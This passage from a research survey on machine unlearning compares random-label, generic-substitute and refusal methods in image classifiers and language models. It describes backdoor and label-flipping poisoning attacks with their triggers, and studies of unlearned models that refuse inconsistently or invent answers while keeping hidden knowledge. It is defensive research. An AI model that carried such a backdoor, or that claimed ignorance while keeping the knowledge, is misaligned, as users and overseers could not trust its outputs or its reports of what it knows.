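With ten classes and f = 0.1, the noise rate is 9%, because a tenth of the relabelled images keep their true label by chance. This assumes that the network trains on the whole dataset. If it trains only on the forget set, f is 1 and the noise rate is 90%.

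| Data used in training | Wrong labels when forgetting 10% | Wrong labels when forgetting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | 9% | 45% |
| Equal numbers of forget and retain images | 45% | 45% |
| The forget set alone | 90% | 90% |

If the program leaves out the true label, these figures rise to 10%, 50% and 100%.

How much influence wrong labels have depends on whether the network has already learned the true ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that networks trained on a mixture of true and random labels from the start could learn the real pattern from the true labels while memorising the random ones. A noise rate of 9% doesn't sound dangerous in that setting, because cats with true labels would greatly outnumber mislabelled cats. Unlearning, however, begins with a network that has already learned the true labels.

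For any training example, the gradient on the logit of its assigned label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. An untrained ten-class network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so this gradient has a size of about 0.9 for every example. If nine labels in a hundred are wrong, the mislabeled examples account for about 9% of the sum of these sizes.

A trained network might give the true label a probability of 0.99. A correctly labelled image then contributes 0.01 to the gradient, while a wrongly labelled one contributes almost 1. If nine of 100 labels are wrong, the 91 correct labels contribute 0.91 and the nine wrong ones about 9.0, so 9% of the labels supply 91% of the total. Wrong labels therefore dominate the first steps of unlearning, even when the network trains on the full retain set.

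The imbalance shrinks as the network becomes less confident. When the probability of the true label falls to 0.9, the correct and wrong labels contribute about equally. With small steps, this could limit the damage to a modest loss of confidence, but a large step can push the network well past that point before the retain data has any effect. Training on the forget set alone leaves no retain data to offset the wrong labels.

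The learning rate schedule also matters because the learning rate scales the noise from randomly drawn labels. When Khosrowshahli and colleagues retrained their classifier, they twice cut the learning rate tenfold during the 182 passes, so any label noise would have had little effect by the end. They kept the learning rate fixed in their unlearning runs. Even if ordinary training tolerates label noise, a short unlearning run may not, particularly if its learning rate is high.

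### Two experiments with very different results

Khosrowshahli and colleagues found that random labels seriously damaged their models. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget a random 10% or 50% of the training images. The table compares their results for random labels and a uniform target with those for fine-tuning on retain data. A lower average gap means a closer match to the retrained model.

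| Share forgotten | Method | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retraining | 94.32% ± 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 10% | Fine-tuning on retain data only | 92.22% ± 3.32 | 8.44 |
| 10% | Random labels | 78.75% ± 22.22 | 18.30 |
| 10% | Uniform target | 91.56% ± 2.97 | 3.24 |
| 50% | Retraining | 79.74% ± 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Fine-tuning on retain data only | 91.71% ± 4.21 | 10.77 |
| 50% | Random labels | 68.53% ± 33.88 | 24.97 |
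| 50% | Uniform target | 92.49% ± 1.54 | 10.70 |

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran almost the same test in *Challenging Forgets* and found very little damage. They also used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, a random 10% forget set and ten passes of unlearning. Their retrained model reached 94.38% test accuracy, nearly identical to the 94.32% in the table. Their random-label model scored 93.74%, a loss of only 0.64 points, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

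The learning rates explain most of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1 and reported ten trials. Khosrowshahli and colleagues averaged five random-label runs, each at a different learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, so their ± figure measures sensitivity to the learning rate, not variation between repeated runs at one setting. An engineer who picked one of the five rates at random could expect an accuracy of 78.75%, compared with the 93.74% that careful tuning can achieve.

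A single bad run could account for much of the lower average. Four runs at about 89% and one at 39% would produce the mean and standard deviation reported for 10% forgetting. For 50% forgetting, four runs at about 83% and one at chance level would come close. Other combinations are possible, but standard deviations of 22 and 34 points mean that the runs differed greatly.

The wrong labels must have made the high learning rates much more harmful, because fine-tuning also used learning rates up to 0.1 and its average test accuracy stayed above 91%.

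The uniform target was tested only at learning rates up to 0.05, so some of its apparent advantage over random labels, which were also tested at 0.1, may come from the lower maximum rate. But SalUn, which uses random labels and updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, also had a maximum rate of 0.05. Its test accuracy at 10% forgetting averaged 88.23%, with a standard deviation of 13.59 points, compared with 2.97 points for the uniform target. This suggests that the uniform target is more stable, as the noise calculation predicts. The uniform target also left the network's accuracy on the forget images almost unchanged, and a method that has little effect on the forget set has less opportunity to damage anything else.

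At 50% forgetting, test accuracy is a better guide to damage than the average gap, because the retrained model's accuracy is so low that a method can improve its gap by losing accuracy. The retrained model's accuracy also has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests a single run. The smallest gap, 6.75, came from a version of the uniform-target method that adjusts the forget and retain gradients so they don't conflict, but its test accuracy was only 84.78%. The simpler version in the table had a larger gap but kept 92.49% test accuracy. Random labels still had much lower test accuracy than the uniform target.

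### Larger forget sets and concentrated labels

Fan and colleagues also varied the size of the forget set. The table gives test accuracy for random labels and for boundary shrinking, which trains on the forget set alone.

| Share forgotten | Retraining | Random labels | Boundary shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.17% | 94.11% | 94.27% |
| 5% | 94.51% | 93.70% | 91.93% |
| 10% | 94.38% | 93.74% | 87.45% |
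| 20% | 94.04% | 93.44% | 72.23% |

Accuracy with random labels hardly changed as the forget set grew from 1% to 20% of the data. With labels drawn from all ten classes, that growth would raise the share of wrong labels in the whole training set from 0.9% to 18%. After the run with a 10% forget set, the network classified 96.4% of the forget images correctly, although about 90% of their assigned labels would have been wrong. It hadn't memorised those labels, presumably because the retain data dominated the training.

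Boundary shrinking did no visible harm with a 1% forget set but caused a drop of almost 22 points with a 20% forget set. Both the missing retain data and the concentrated labels would be expected to cause damage, and this experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that relabelling a small forget set without retain data can be safe. With a larger forget set, each pass contains more steps on wrong labels and no retain data to offset them.

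The forget set's composition also affects the damage. When Li and colleagues ran boundary shrinking on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images drawn from all the classes, test accuracy was 93.17%, slightly above the retrained model's 92.93%. When they took the 1,000 images from a single class, accuracy fell to 82.82%, compared with 93.03% for the retrained model. Both tests used the same number of wrong labels, but in the second they covered a fifth of one class, whose other images are the closest neighbours of the relabelled ones.

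Fan and colleagues also searched for the forget set that would be hardest to unlearn, rather than drawing one at random. They looked for the 10% of images on which the network would keep the lowest loss after unlearning. These were mostly typical images that the network could classify correctly by learning from the others. With this forget set, boundary shrinking reduced test accuracy to 72.07%, but random labels again did little harm, leaving it at 93.83% compared with 94.66% for retraining.

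That small loss of accuracy came with a large change in the network's behaviour on the forget images. A membership-inference test classed 96.7% of them as absent from the training data, compared with 0.0% for the model retrained without them. The images were so typical that the retrained model classified them as easily as ordinary training data. Random labels made the network treat them as unusual, which Fan and colleagues call a "false sense of unlearning effectiveness". For the random forget set, the figures were 28.0% with random labels and 12.9% with retraining. Stable test accuracy under label noise therefore doesn't mean that the network is otherwise unaffected.

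### Wider benchmarks and failed runs

Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper instead of doing their own tuning. They didn't test plain random labels, so SalUn is the closest substitute. FCS is the closest to a uniform target. It first flattens the network's outputs on the forget set, then trains the network to separate them from those on the retain set, and also trains on the retain set.

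| Forget set | Retraining | SalUn | FCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images from all classes | 92.93% | 92.64% | 92.28% |
| 1,000 images from one class | 93.03% | 93.13% | 91.57% |
| One whole class | 84.15% | 84.33% | 83.42% |
| 1,000 images with the lowest loss | 92.82% | 92.84% | 92.12% |

Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops only slightly in every row. Apart from the whole-class test, the forget sets make up only 2% of the training data, so even a plain random-label method would have a noise rate of 1.8%. The paper gives one figure for each method without a measure of spread, so the results don't show how often either method fails.

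The same benchmark reports a test accuracy of 69.70% for "Amnesiac" on images from all classes, but this is the method that subtracts stored updates, so the result is not evidence against random labels.

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Deep Unlearn*. They tested 18 methods on five image datasets with a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, in nine combinations of dataset and model. Their random-label method trains on the forget and retain sets together and redraws the forget labels on every pass. They tried 300 settings for each method, then used the best one on networks trained from ten different random initialisations, repeating the original training as Lanyon and colleagues advise.

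Cadet and colleagues conclude that random labels don't consistently outperform other methods across datasets, and that it is inadequate to compare a new method only with weak baselines such as random labels or gradient ascent. Plain fine-tuning was more reliable once they had tuned it properly. FCS, a flattening method, won the unlearning competition at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference, but they found it less reliable on other datasets and networks.

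Their tuning procedure scores each setting partly by how close its accuracy comes to the retrained model's. This limits how well the results apply in practice, since anyone who has a retrained model doesn't need unlearning. An engineer without one can still detect a collapse, because accuracy on retained and test images would fall sharply, but can't easily tell how much forgetting is right.

These papers also treat failed runs differently. Khosrowshahli and colleagues average over every learning rate, so one collapse can lower the score of a method that usually works. Fan and colleagues search for settings first and discard bad ones before the reported trials begin. Cadet and colleagues place a method in a separate "Failed" group for any dataset and network on which it doesn't produce ten usable models. An engineer with time to test several settings can expect results more like those of Fan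 and colleagues, while someone who needs to process deletion requests automatically has more reason to worry about the collapses that Khosrowshahli and colleagues include.

### Relabelling as a remedy for poisoned data

Engineers can also use random labels against an attack. Suppose an attacker has changed 10% of the "cat" labels to "truck" and the engineer has found all of them. Drawing new labels for these images at random from the ten classes corrects only about a tenth of them, but it works because it spreads the remaining errors across nine classes, which breaks up the attacker's pattern. Before the repair, 90% of the cats had the label "cat" and 10% had "truck". Afterwards, 91% have "cat" and 1% have each other label.

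An engineer who knows the true labels can do better by restoring them. Warnecke and colleagues did this with influence functions, which estimate how the parameters would change if some of the training data were different. They calculated the effect of replacing the flipped labels with the correct ones and updated only the network's final, fully connected layers. None of the methods they tested completely removed the effect of the attack, but their updates and plain fine-tuning both came close to the original accuracy.

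Li and colleagues tested whether unlearning could remove two kinds of poisoning, assuming that the model's owner had identified all the poisoned images. One was label flipping, in which they swapped labels within five pairs of classes, such as airplanes and trucks. SalUn and FCS were among the methods that restored test accuracy and stopped the network from giving many of the poisoned images their false labels. Both still worked when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. With 5,000 poisoned images, boundary shrinking preserved accuracy, but the network still gave nearly all of those images their false labels.

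Their other test used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give wrong outputs when the input contains a particular signal. They added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to the corner of 5,000 training images and labelled them all as airplanes, the first class in CIFAR-10. The trained network then classified ordinary images normally but labelled images with the patch as airplanes. SalUn removed this behaviour and kept accuracy on clean images high. FCS also kept accuracy on clean images, but the model still labelled 35% of the images with the patch as airplanes. A retrained model labelled about 10% of them as airplanes, because a tenth of the test images really are airplanes.

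Random labels can plausibly break the link between the patch and the attacker's answer, because the patch no longer predicts any particular class. But the test measured only accuracy on clean images and how often the patch produced the attacker's answer. A network that gave a random answer to every image with the patch would also pass, whereas a retrained model should usually recognise what the image shows. The difference between SalUn and FCS doesn't show whether random labels or flattening is better for this purpose, because both methods have other components.

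*Delta-Influence* (2024) cites a finding that existing unlearning methods fail to remove poisoning even when the engineer has identified all the manipulated data, and that only retraining without that data works. This contradicts the more positive results from Li and colleagues. They also found that success varied with the type of attack, so a good result against one backdoor is weak evidence that a method would work against another.

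Assuming that the engineer has found every poisoned image is also optimistic. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tests methods on both a backdoor and swapped labels when only some of the manipulated data has been identified. *Delta-Influence* cites evidence that even retraining from scratch failed to eliminate relatively simple backdoors when only a random half of the manipulated images had been removed.

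Random relabelling would have the same problem. Suppose an engineer finds half of the 5,000 images with the patch and gives them random labels. The other half keep the label "airplane", and about a tenth of the relabelled ones get it again by chance, so about 55% of the images with the patch have the attacker's label and about 5% have each of the others. The pattern is weaker than when all of them had the attacker's label, but "airplane" is still by far the most common. The undetected images are also part of the retain set, so the retain loss that protects the network's accuracy continues to reinforce the backdoor.

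## Random and false answers in language models

Random-label unlearning in an image classifier draws wrong labels from a short list. Almost any text could follow a question to a language model, so an engineer applying the method there has to choose what kind of wrong answer to train on.

Suppose the forget set includes the question "What did Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father do for a living?" Hsiao is one of TOFU's invented authors, and her father was a civil engineer. The table gives an example of each common type of replacement answer.

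| Replacement | Example of a training answer | What the model learns if training succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated response | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | To answer with fluent text about something else |
| Plausible false answer | "He was a makeup artist." | A specific false fact about this family |
| Generic substitute | "He worked in a shop", or whatever the model would guess about a stranger | To treat Hsiao like anyone it has never heard of |
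| Refusal | "I'm not sure about that topic." | To decline to answer |

The false answer and the generic substitute both make a claim about the father that can be right only by chance. The refusal makes no claim about him, but "I'm not sure" is untrue if the model can still give the answer when asked another way.

### Unrelated responses

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used unrelated responses to stop language models from answering harmful questions. They collected N responses from a set of ordinary questions and answers, and trained the model to give them to each harmful question x. The loss for one question is

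−(1/N) × Σ log p(rⱼ | x)

where rⱼ is the jth response. They combined this with gradient ascent on the harmful answer and a KL divergence term that kept the model's predictions on ordinary questions close to the original model's.

Because the loss averages over all the responses, training on it resembles training on random labels that are redrawn on every pass. If the responses are all different, the loss is lowest when the model gives each one a probability of 1/N. With 100 responses, the entropy of the whole reply is log 100, or 4.6, compared with about 207 for a reply of 20 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000. The model therefore has to be uncertain about which response to give, but can predict the rest confidently once it has written the first few words. In principle, this should harm grammar much less than making every token equally likely. Yao and colleagues similarly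 argue that training on grammatical responses helps the model keep writing coherently.

Their results only partly support this. They scored answers to ordinary questions with a reward model, a separate network that rates answer quality. Adding unrelated responses to gradient ascent improved the score for all three models tested. For Llama-2-7B, it rose from −4.25 to −3.44, close to the original model's −3.34. But when they used the same method to remove the text of a Harry Potter novel, adding unrelated responses slightly lowered the scores for all three models.

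Two of the models that unlearned harmful answers with unrelated responses scored about 0.6 higher than before unlearning. Yao and colleagues attribute this to chance in sampling the answers. If chance can raise a score by 0.6, it could also account for much of the apparent benefit of the unrelated responses, which was 0.3 to 0.9.

The unlearned models also rarely gave the kind of response they were trained to give. Most replies to harmful questions were blank space or nonsense, and most continuations of the novel repeated a single character. Gradient ascent probably influenced the outputs more than training on unrelated responses did, so these experiments show little about the effect of that training by itself.

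### Generic substitutes and the errors they cause

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books by giving it the answers of a model that had never read them. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in four steps:

1. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the books and suggested a generic replacement for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts".
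2. They made these replacements in the text and recorded the original model's logits v for each next token.
3. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it favour Harry Potter words even more. Wherever this copy gave a token a higher logit than v, they lowered the token's score: v_generic = v − α × max(0, v_copy − v), with α = 5.
4. They took the token with the highest score as the new label and trained the original model to predict it from the unaltered text.

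The method has no separate retain set, but its labels give the model's other abilities some protection. Most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot, and the new label for those words is usually what the model would have predicted anyway, so only the labels tied to the books change much. After 120 training steps, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Losses on general benchmarks were small for a method without retain data. Accuracy fell from 0.440 to 0.414 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, and from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

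The substitutes caused a different kind of damage when they contradicted the surrounding text. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model reads the first "Harry" but learns to predict "Jon" in place of the second. Eldan and Russinovich found that this made the model's writing inconsistent. They fixed it by leaving repeated names out of the loss and lowering the scores of replacement names that had already appeared.

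The model also gave false answers about the books. Asked who Harry Potter is, it described him as "a British actor, writer, and director". It called Snape a character from the television comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. Asked to name fictional schools, it still listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by another author. The training labels were generic continuations of the books, not invented biographies, so the model probably made up these claims in place of the associations it had lost.

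Whether these answers count as failures depends on the aim. A model that had never encountered the books might well guess that Harry Potter was an actor, so that answer could be right if the aim is to match a model retrained without them. The user still gets a wrong answer, however. Yao and colleagues criticise the method for this reason, arguing that giving no answer is better than giving an incorrect one.

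Training on false answers about one subject might also make a model less truthful about others, for example by teaching it to output a guess instead of "I don't know". The benchmarks that Eldan and Russinovich used can't rule this out, because they test whether the model can pick the best of several given answers, not whether it makes things up when it writes freely. The researchers warn that the model may forget more than the books, such as the Wikipedia article about them, but they assume that further training on related material would easily repair this.

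Eldan and Russinovich's method may also suit Harry Potter unusually well, because the books are full of distinctive names that GPT-4 could recognise and replace. They expect more difficulty with non-fiction, where the model may have to forget an idea instead of a name.

### How the new answers spread to other questions

Relabelling one photograph of a cat can change a classifier's answers for similar photographs, and training a language model on a false answer to one question can change its answers to similar questions. If a model is trained to say that Hsiao's father was a makeup artist, "makeup artist" also becomes more likely when someone asks about another author's father in the same words. These changes partly cancel out if each question in the forget set has a different false answer.

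Refusals are similar to one another, so they don't cancel out. Yuan and colleagues drew refusals from a list of 100, but most such phrases start in one of a few ways, such as "I'm not" or "I can't". Training a model to answer every forget question with a refusal is therefore like relabelling every cat in the forget set as a truck, which harms the model's ability to recognise the remaining cats more than spreading the wrong labels over many classes does.

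Yuan and colleagues found on TOFU that refusals can spread to questions the model should still answer. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse the forget questions, and used the ordinary training loss on the other invented authors to preserve its answers about them. After the model unlearned 1% of the authors, ROUGE on the others was 0.47, compared with 0.88 under a better retain loss. After it unlearned 5%, ROUGE was 0.01 on the other authors and zero on general world facts.

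But the model still gave the correct answers about the other authors an average probability of 0.74 per token. Both results can be true because this score is the average probability of each correct token when the model is given the correct tokens before it. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, the first has a probability of 0.01, and the others average 0.95. The score is then 0.90, although the model would almost never start the answer itself and, after writing "I'm" instead of "The", would complete a refusal.

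This also helps explain why the ordinary retain loss gives so little protection. The loss includes a term for every token in the correct answer, but only the first few determine whether the model answers or refuses. Yuan and colleagues add that the loss doesn't directly penalise refusals on retained questions.

The format of the retain data can add to the problem. Yao and colleagues found that if the forget set contains questions and the retain set contains passages from books, the model can learn to respond to the format alone. It could then treat every question as one to forget. They recommend using retain data in the same format as the forget data, although the TOFU results show that this isn't always enough.

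### A loss that penalises unwanted refusals

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is an *answer-preservation loss*, which replaces the ordinary retain loss. For a retained question x, its correct answer and a refusal drawn from the list, the loss is

(1/β) × log(1 + [p(refusal | x) ÷ p(answer | x)]^β)

with β = 0.1. It is close to zero when the answer is overwhelmingly more likely than the refusal. Each training step raises log p(answer) and lowers log p(refusal), and multiplies both changes by the weight

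W = 1 ÷ (1 + [p(answer | x) ÷ p(refusal | x)]^β)

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the ratio between two replies can be enormous. W is about 0.06 if the answer is a trillion times as likely as the refusal, 0.5 if they are equally likely, and 0.94 if the refusal is a trillion times as likely. The protection therefore gets stronger as refusals start to spread. The step includes gradient ascent on the refusal, but this ascent weakens as the refusal becomes less likely, which makes it safer than ordinary gradient ascent.

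On TOFU, the new loss kept utility at about 0.75 for all three sizes of forget set. With the ordinary retain loss, utility was 0.67 when the forget set was 1% of the data, 0.00 at 5% and 0.06 at 10%.

The results were similar when Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to forget 20 real people, a test Yuan and colleagues also used for maximum-entropy unlearning. The table includes preference training, which teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true statements over common misconceptions. The average also covers two other tests.

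| Method | Neighbour utility | Forget efficacy | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.615 | 0.304 | 0.638 | 0.511 | 0.361 | 0.566 |
| Refusals, ordinary retain loss | 0.000 | 0.821 | 0.625 | 0.248 | 0.324 | 0.493 |
| Preference training, ordinary retain loss | 0.000 | 0.857 | 0.622 | 0.086 | 0.318 | 0.452 |
| Refusals, answer-preservation loss | 0.531 | 0.824 | 0.620 | 0.336 | 0.271 | 0.499 |

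With the ordinary retain loss, the model refused nearly every question about people who weren't in the forget set. Its MMLU score fell by only about one point, so an engineer relying on that test would have missed the problem. MMLU is multiple-choice, which leaves little room for a refusal. The average token probability of the correct answers about neighbours even rose slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355.

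Answer preservation restored neighbour utility to 0.53, a little above the 0.49 from maximum-entropy unlearning. It didn't fully restore the model's ability to answer short factual questions, measured by TriviaQA, and its average score on the general tests was lower than that of maximum-entropy unlearning.

Answer preservation also depends on having enough suitable retain data. Over a series of nine TOFU deletion requests, the retain set shrank to 10% of the authors, and utility with answer preservation fell almost to zero by the end. The model still answered questions about the retained authors but did badly on real authors and world facts. Yuan and colleagues prevented most of the decline by adding general instructions from another dataset to bring the retain set up to 2,000 examples.

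### Effects on truthfulness

Answer preservation had the lowest TruthfulQA score in the table, 0.271 compared with 0.361 for the original model. This may be because it trains the model not to admit ignorance on retained questions, which could encourage guessing elsewhere. But the drop disappeared when Yuan and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The TruthfulQA score was then 0.362, and the TriviaQA score also recovered, to 0.471. The drop therefore depends on how the weights are updated as well as on the loss function.

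However, LoRA didn't stop refusals from spreading. With the ordinary retain loss, neighbour utility was still zero, even though the average on the five general tests was 0.557, close to the original model's.

TruthfulQA is also an unreliable measure of honesty in a damaged model. Gradient ascent with retain data raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.361 to 0.393, even though the model's TriviaQA score fell from 0.511 to 0.074, which means it had lost most of its ability to answer factual questions.

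Unlearning can also produce false answers that the model was never trained to give. After unlearning with NPO, the slowed form of gradient ascent, and retain data, the model's answers about neighbours still shared much of their wording with the correct ones (ROUGE 0.54). But only 13% of them passed a separate model's check for factual agreement, down from 63% before unlearning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model tended to give relevant but incorrect answers.

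### Honesty as a separate test

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, propose a test for unlearned models. Under their definition of *honest unlearning*, the model should keep its abilities on the retain set and continue to report what it knows. On the forget set, it should lose the knowledge, say that it doesn't know, and keep saying so when asked again. Reproducing the forgotten fact, inventing a substitute and withdrawing a refusal after a mild follow-up all count as dishonest.

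Researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, to forget hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark. They then asked it roughly 1,200 questions on the subject and counted refusals. After each refusal, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and requested a yes or no. They counted a "yes" or another refusal as consistent.

The table includes RMU, which trains the model so that its internal activations on the forget texts move towards a random vector.

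| Method | Refused the first time | Refused and stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

After maximum-entropy unlearning, the model gave answers like "I don't know" to only 4% of questions. This is unsurprising because the method's loss rewards flat predictions, and "I don't know" requires confident predictions of particular words. The test detects refusals by looking for typical phrases, so the other 96% of answers may include gibberish and correct answers as well as invented ones. The difference matters because gibberish is less likely than an invented answer to mislead anyone.

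The method also harmed some of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 54.0%, and it answered 1,496 questions correctly in a general set, down from 1,591. It still followed instructions in 98.4% of cases, compared with 99.0% before.

Refusal training without RMU often hid the knowledge without removing it. On a second model with eight billion parameters, which the paper names inconsistently, accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.1% to 70.7% after refusal training with answer preservation. The model refused 15% of the open questions, and it kept refusing after the follow-up in only about a third of those cases.

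Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. With the options in random order, the model with refusal training picked it 22.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the original model. When they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the model with refusal training picked that sentence 19.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the original. The increase therefore had little to do with the meaning of "I don't know".

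Some of the evidence against refusal training depends on how Gu and colleagues carried it out. Their training answers included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." Someone who says this may know the answer but be unwilling to give it. They could honestly reply "no" when asked whether they are sure they don't know, but the test would count that as inconsistent. The results therefore show that refusals were unstable, but an inconsistent answer doesn't always mean the model lied.

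After refusal training, Zephyr followed instructions only 26.6% of the time, a fall of 72 percentage points, while the second model still followed them every time.

Gu and colleagues designed their own method, ReVa, to produce refusals that last. They recorded a model's average internal state as it was about to answer 20 impossible questions, such as how many neurons a particular stranger has. They then trained the model to enter a similar state when it read the forget texts. Applied after RMU, ReVa produced more consistent refusals than refusal training did. With repeated questioning, though, the refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. Without RMU first, ReVa had almost no effect.

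They reject generic substitutes such as those of Eldan and Russinovich because, under their definition of honesty, an invented fact misleads the user more than an admission of ignorance. They didn't test the method, but note that it relies on distinctive names, which makes it hard to apply to a broad subject such as hazardous biology.

Retraining also produces false answers, and the retrained TOFU model has a hallucination rate of 74%. This is the strongest reason not to blame false answers entirely on unlearning. The error rate after unlearning has to be compared with that 74% before unlearning is blamed for an invented answer about a father's occupation.

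The 74% figure may not apply to other retrained models. This one had just been trained on thousands of questions about invented authors, each with a direct answer, which probably made it more likely to answer similar questions. A model trained on when to say "I don't know" might invent fewer answers.

Yuan and colleagues also point out that people may believe and spread an invented answer about a real person. That person might then have to reveal the true facts to correct it, which would defeat the purpose of asking for deletion. An engineer protecting someone's privacy therefore has good reason to prefer a refusal, even if a retrained model would have guessed.

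## What the outputs reveal and what the weights retain

If a model answers questions about everyone except one person, it's a fair guess that the person asked for their data to be deleted. A photograph the model was made to forget can stand out in the same way if the model is unusually uncertain about it or unusually often wrong. Researchers call this the *Streisand effect*, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous.

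Suppose an attacker has 10,000 photographs and an engineer has made a ten-class network forget 100 of them. The entropy of the network's output is above 2.2 for 90 of the forgotten photographs and for 99 of the other 9,900. So 48% of the 189 photographs above that level are forgotten ones, compared with 1% of the whole collection. The attacker learns that these photographs were probably in the training data, and that someone wanted them removed.

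The same test would fail against a retrained model, which handles the removed photographs like any others outside its training data. On CIFAR-10, a retrained model still classified 94% of them correctly. Near-uniform outputs and consistent errors would both be unusual for a retrained model, especially if the random labels exclude the true one and so make it the least likely answer.

### The entropy of a forgotten class

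Chen and colleagues looked for this effect after removing a whole class from a CIFAR-10 network. They plotted histograms of the entropy of its outputs. The original network was more confident about its training images, including those of the class to be forgotten, than about test images. A network retrained without the class was clearly less confident about that class. Fine-tuning on random labels raised the entropy for the forgotten class so much that the histogram no longer resembled the retrained network's.

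They suggest that the network may have been assigning all the forgotten images to one class, but their accuracy figures contradict this. If every forgotten image had received the same label, accuracy on the forgotten class would have been 0% or 100%, but it was 10.40%.

The 10.40% accuracy on the class's 5,000 training images is close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, though Chen and colleagues also treat it as a sign that the network hadn't fully erased the class. If each image had an independent one-in-ten chance of a correct answer, accuracy would typically fall within about 0.4 points of 10%. Accuracy on test images of the same class was 7.50%, somewhat below chance, but a single network can favour some classes over others, so its errors aren't really independent.

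The retrained network, which had never learned to use that label, scored 0.00%. The 10.40% score therefore shows that random-label unlearning did not match retraining, but it isn't evidence that any knowledge remained.

A low score on the paper's membership-inference test can also be a bad sign, because the target is the attack's success rate on the retrained network. On CIFAR-10, random labels brought the rate below that target, so the forgotten images looked less like training data than they would have after retraining. On photographs of ten celebrities, random labels left the rate above the target, so the forgotten faces still looked like training data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the basic patterns of faces being harder to erase.

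### Finding the missing class

Removing a whole class leaves evidence however well the method works, because the network still has a label for something it can no longer recognise. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, tested whether an attacker could identify the missing class from the unlearned network alone. In a face recognition system, where each class is a person, a successful attack would reveal who had asked for deletion.

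Some of their attacks compare the weights of the network's last layer with those of small classifiers trained on known data. Others generate artificial inputs for each class and check whether the network is less confident about one class than the rest. The success rate is the share of classes that the attack correctly labels as forgotten or not forgotten. The table gives averages over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. The last column gives the success rate of labelling every class as not forgotten.

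| Attack | Classes removed | Random labels | Retraining | "No class is missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in weights | 1 | 92.5% | 93.8% | 90% |
| Differences in weights | 3 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 70% |
| Artificial inputs, with access to weights | 1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Artificial inputs, with access to weights | 3 | 94.5% | 89.0% | 70% |
| Artificial inputs, outputs only | 1 | 77.4% | 78.5% | 90% |
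| Artificial inputs, outputs only | 3 | 77.6% | 77.1% | 70% |

Zheng and colleagues compare their results with a baseline of 50%, which makes the attacks look stronger than they are. When one class is missing, the attack that uses only outputs does worse than an attacker who never names any class as missing. The attacks that use the weights are much more convincing, particularly the one that identified the single missing class every time after random-label unlearning.

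In most rows, though, the retrained networks are about as easy to attack as the random-label ones. The largest difference is 5.5 points, when three classes are missing and the attacker can see the weights. Most of this leakage therefore comes from removing a whole class, and changing the unlearning method wouldn't prevent it. The comparison doesn't include any method that flattens outputs.

The random-label networks in this study scored 0.00% on the removed classes for all four datasets, while Chen and colleagues found 10.40%. This difference would be expected if Chen and colleagues drew labels from all ten classes, since Zheng and colleagues used only incorrect ones. On three of the datasets, the retrained network also scored close to zero, so the random-label network nearly matched its accuracy on the removed classes. On MNIST, the retrained network scored 28.30%, which is odd for a network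 that never trained on the removed class.

### Slightly altered photographs

An unlearned network might match the retrained one on a forgotten photograph but not on a slightly altered copy. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, measure this as *residual knowledge*. They make small random changes to a forget image and compute

r = (chance that the unlearned network is correct) ÷ (chance that the retrained network is correct)

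If the unlearned network recognises 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained one recognises 40, r is 1.5. A value above one suggests that the unlearned network retains some information about the photograph. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forget images showed residual knowledge when the changes were very small. Methods that only fine-tune on retain data had high values, much like the original network.

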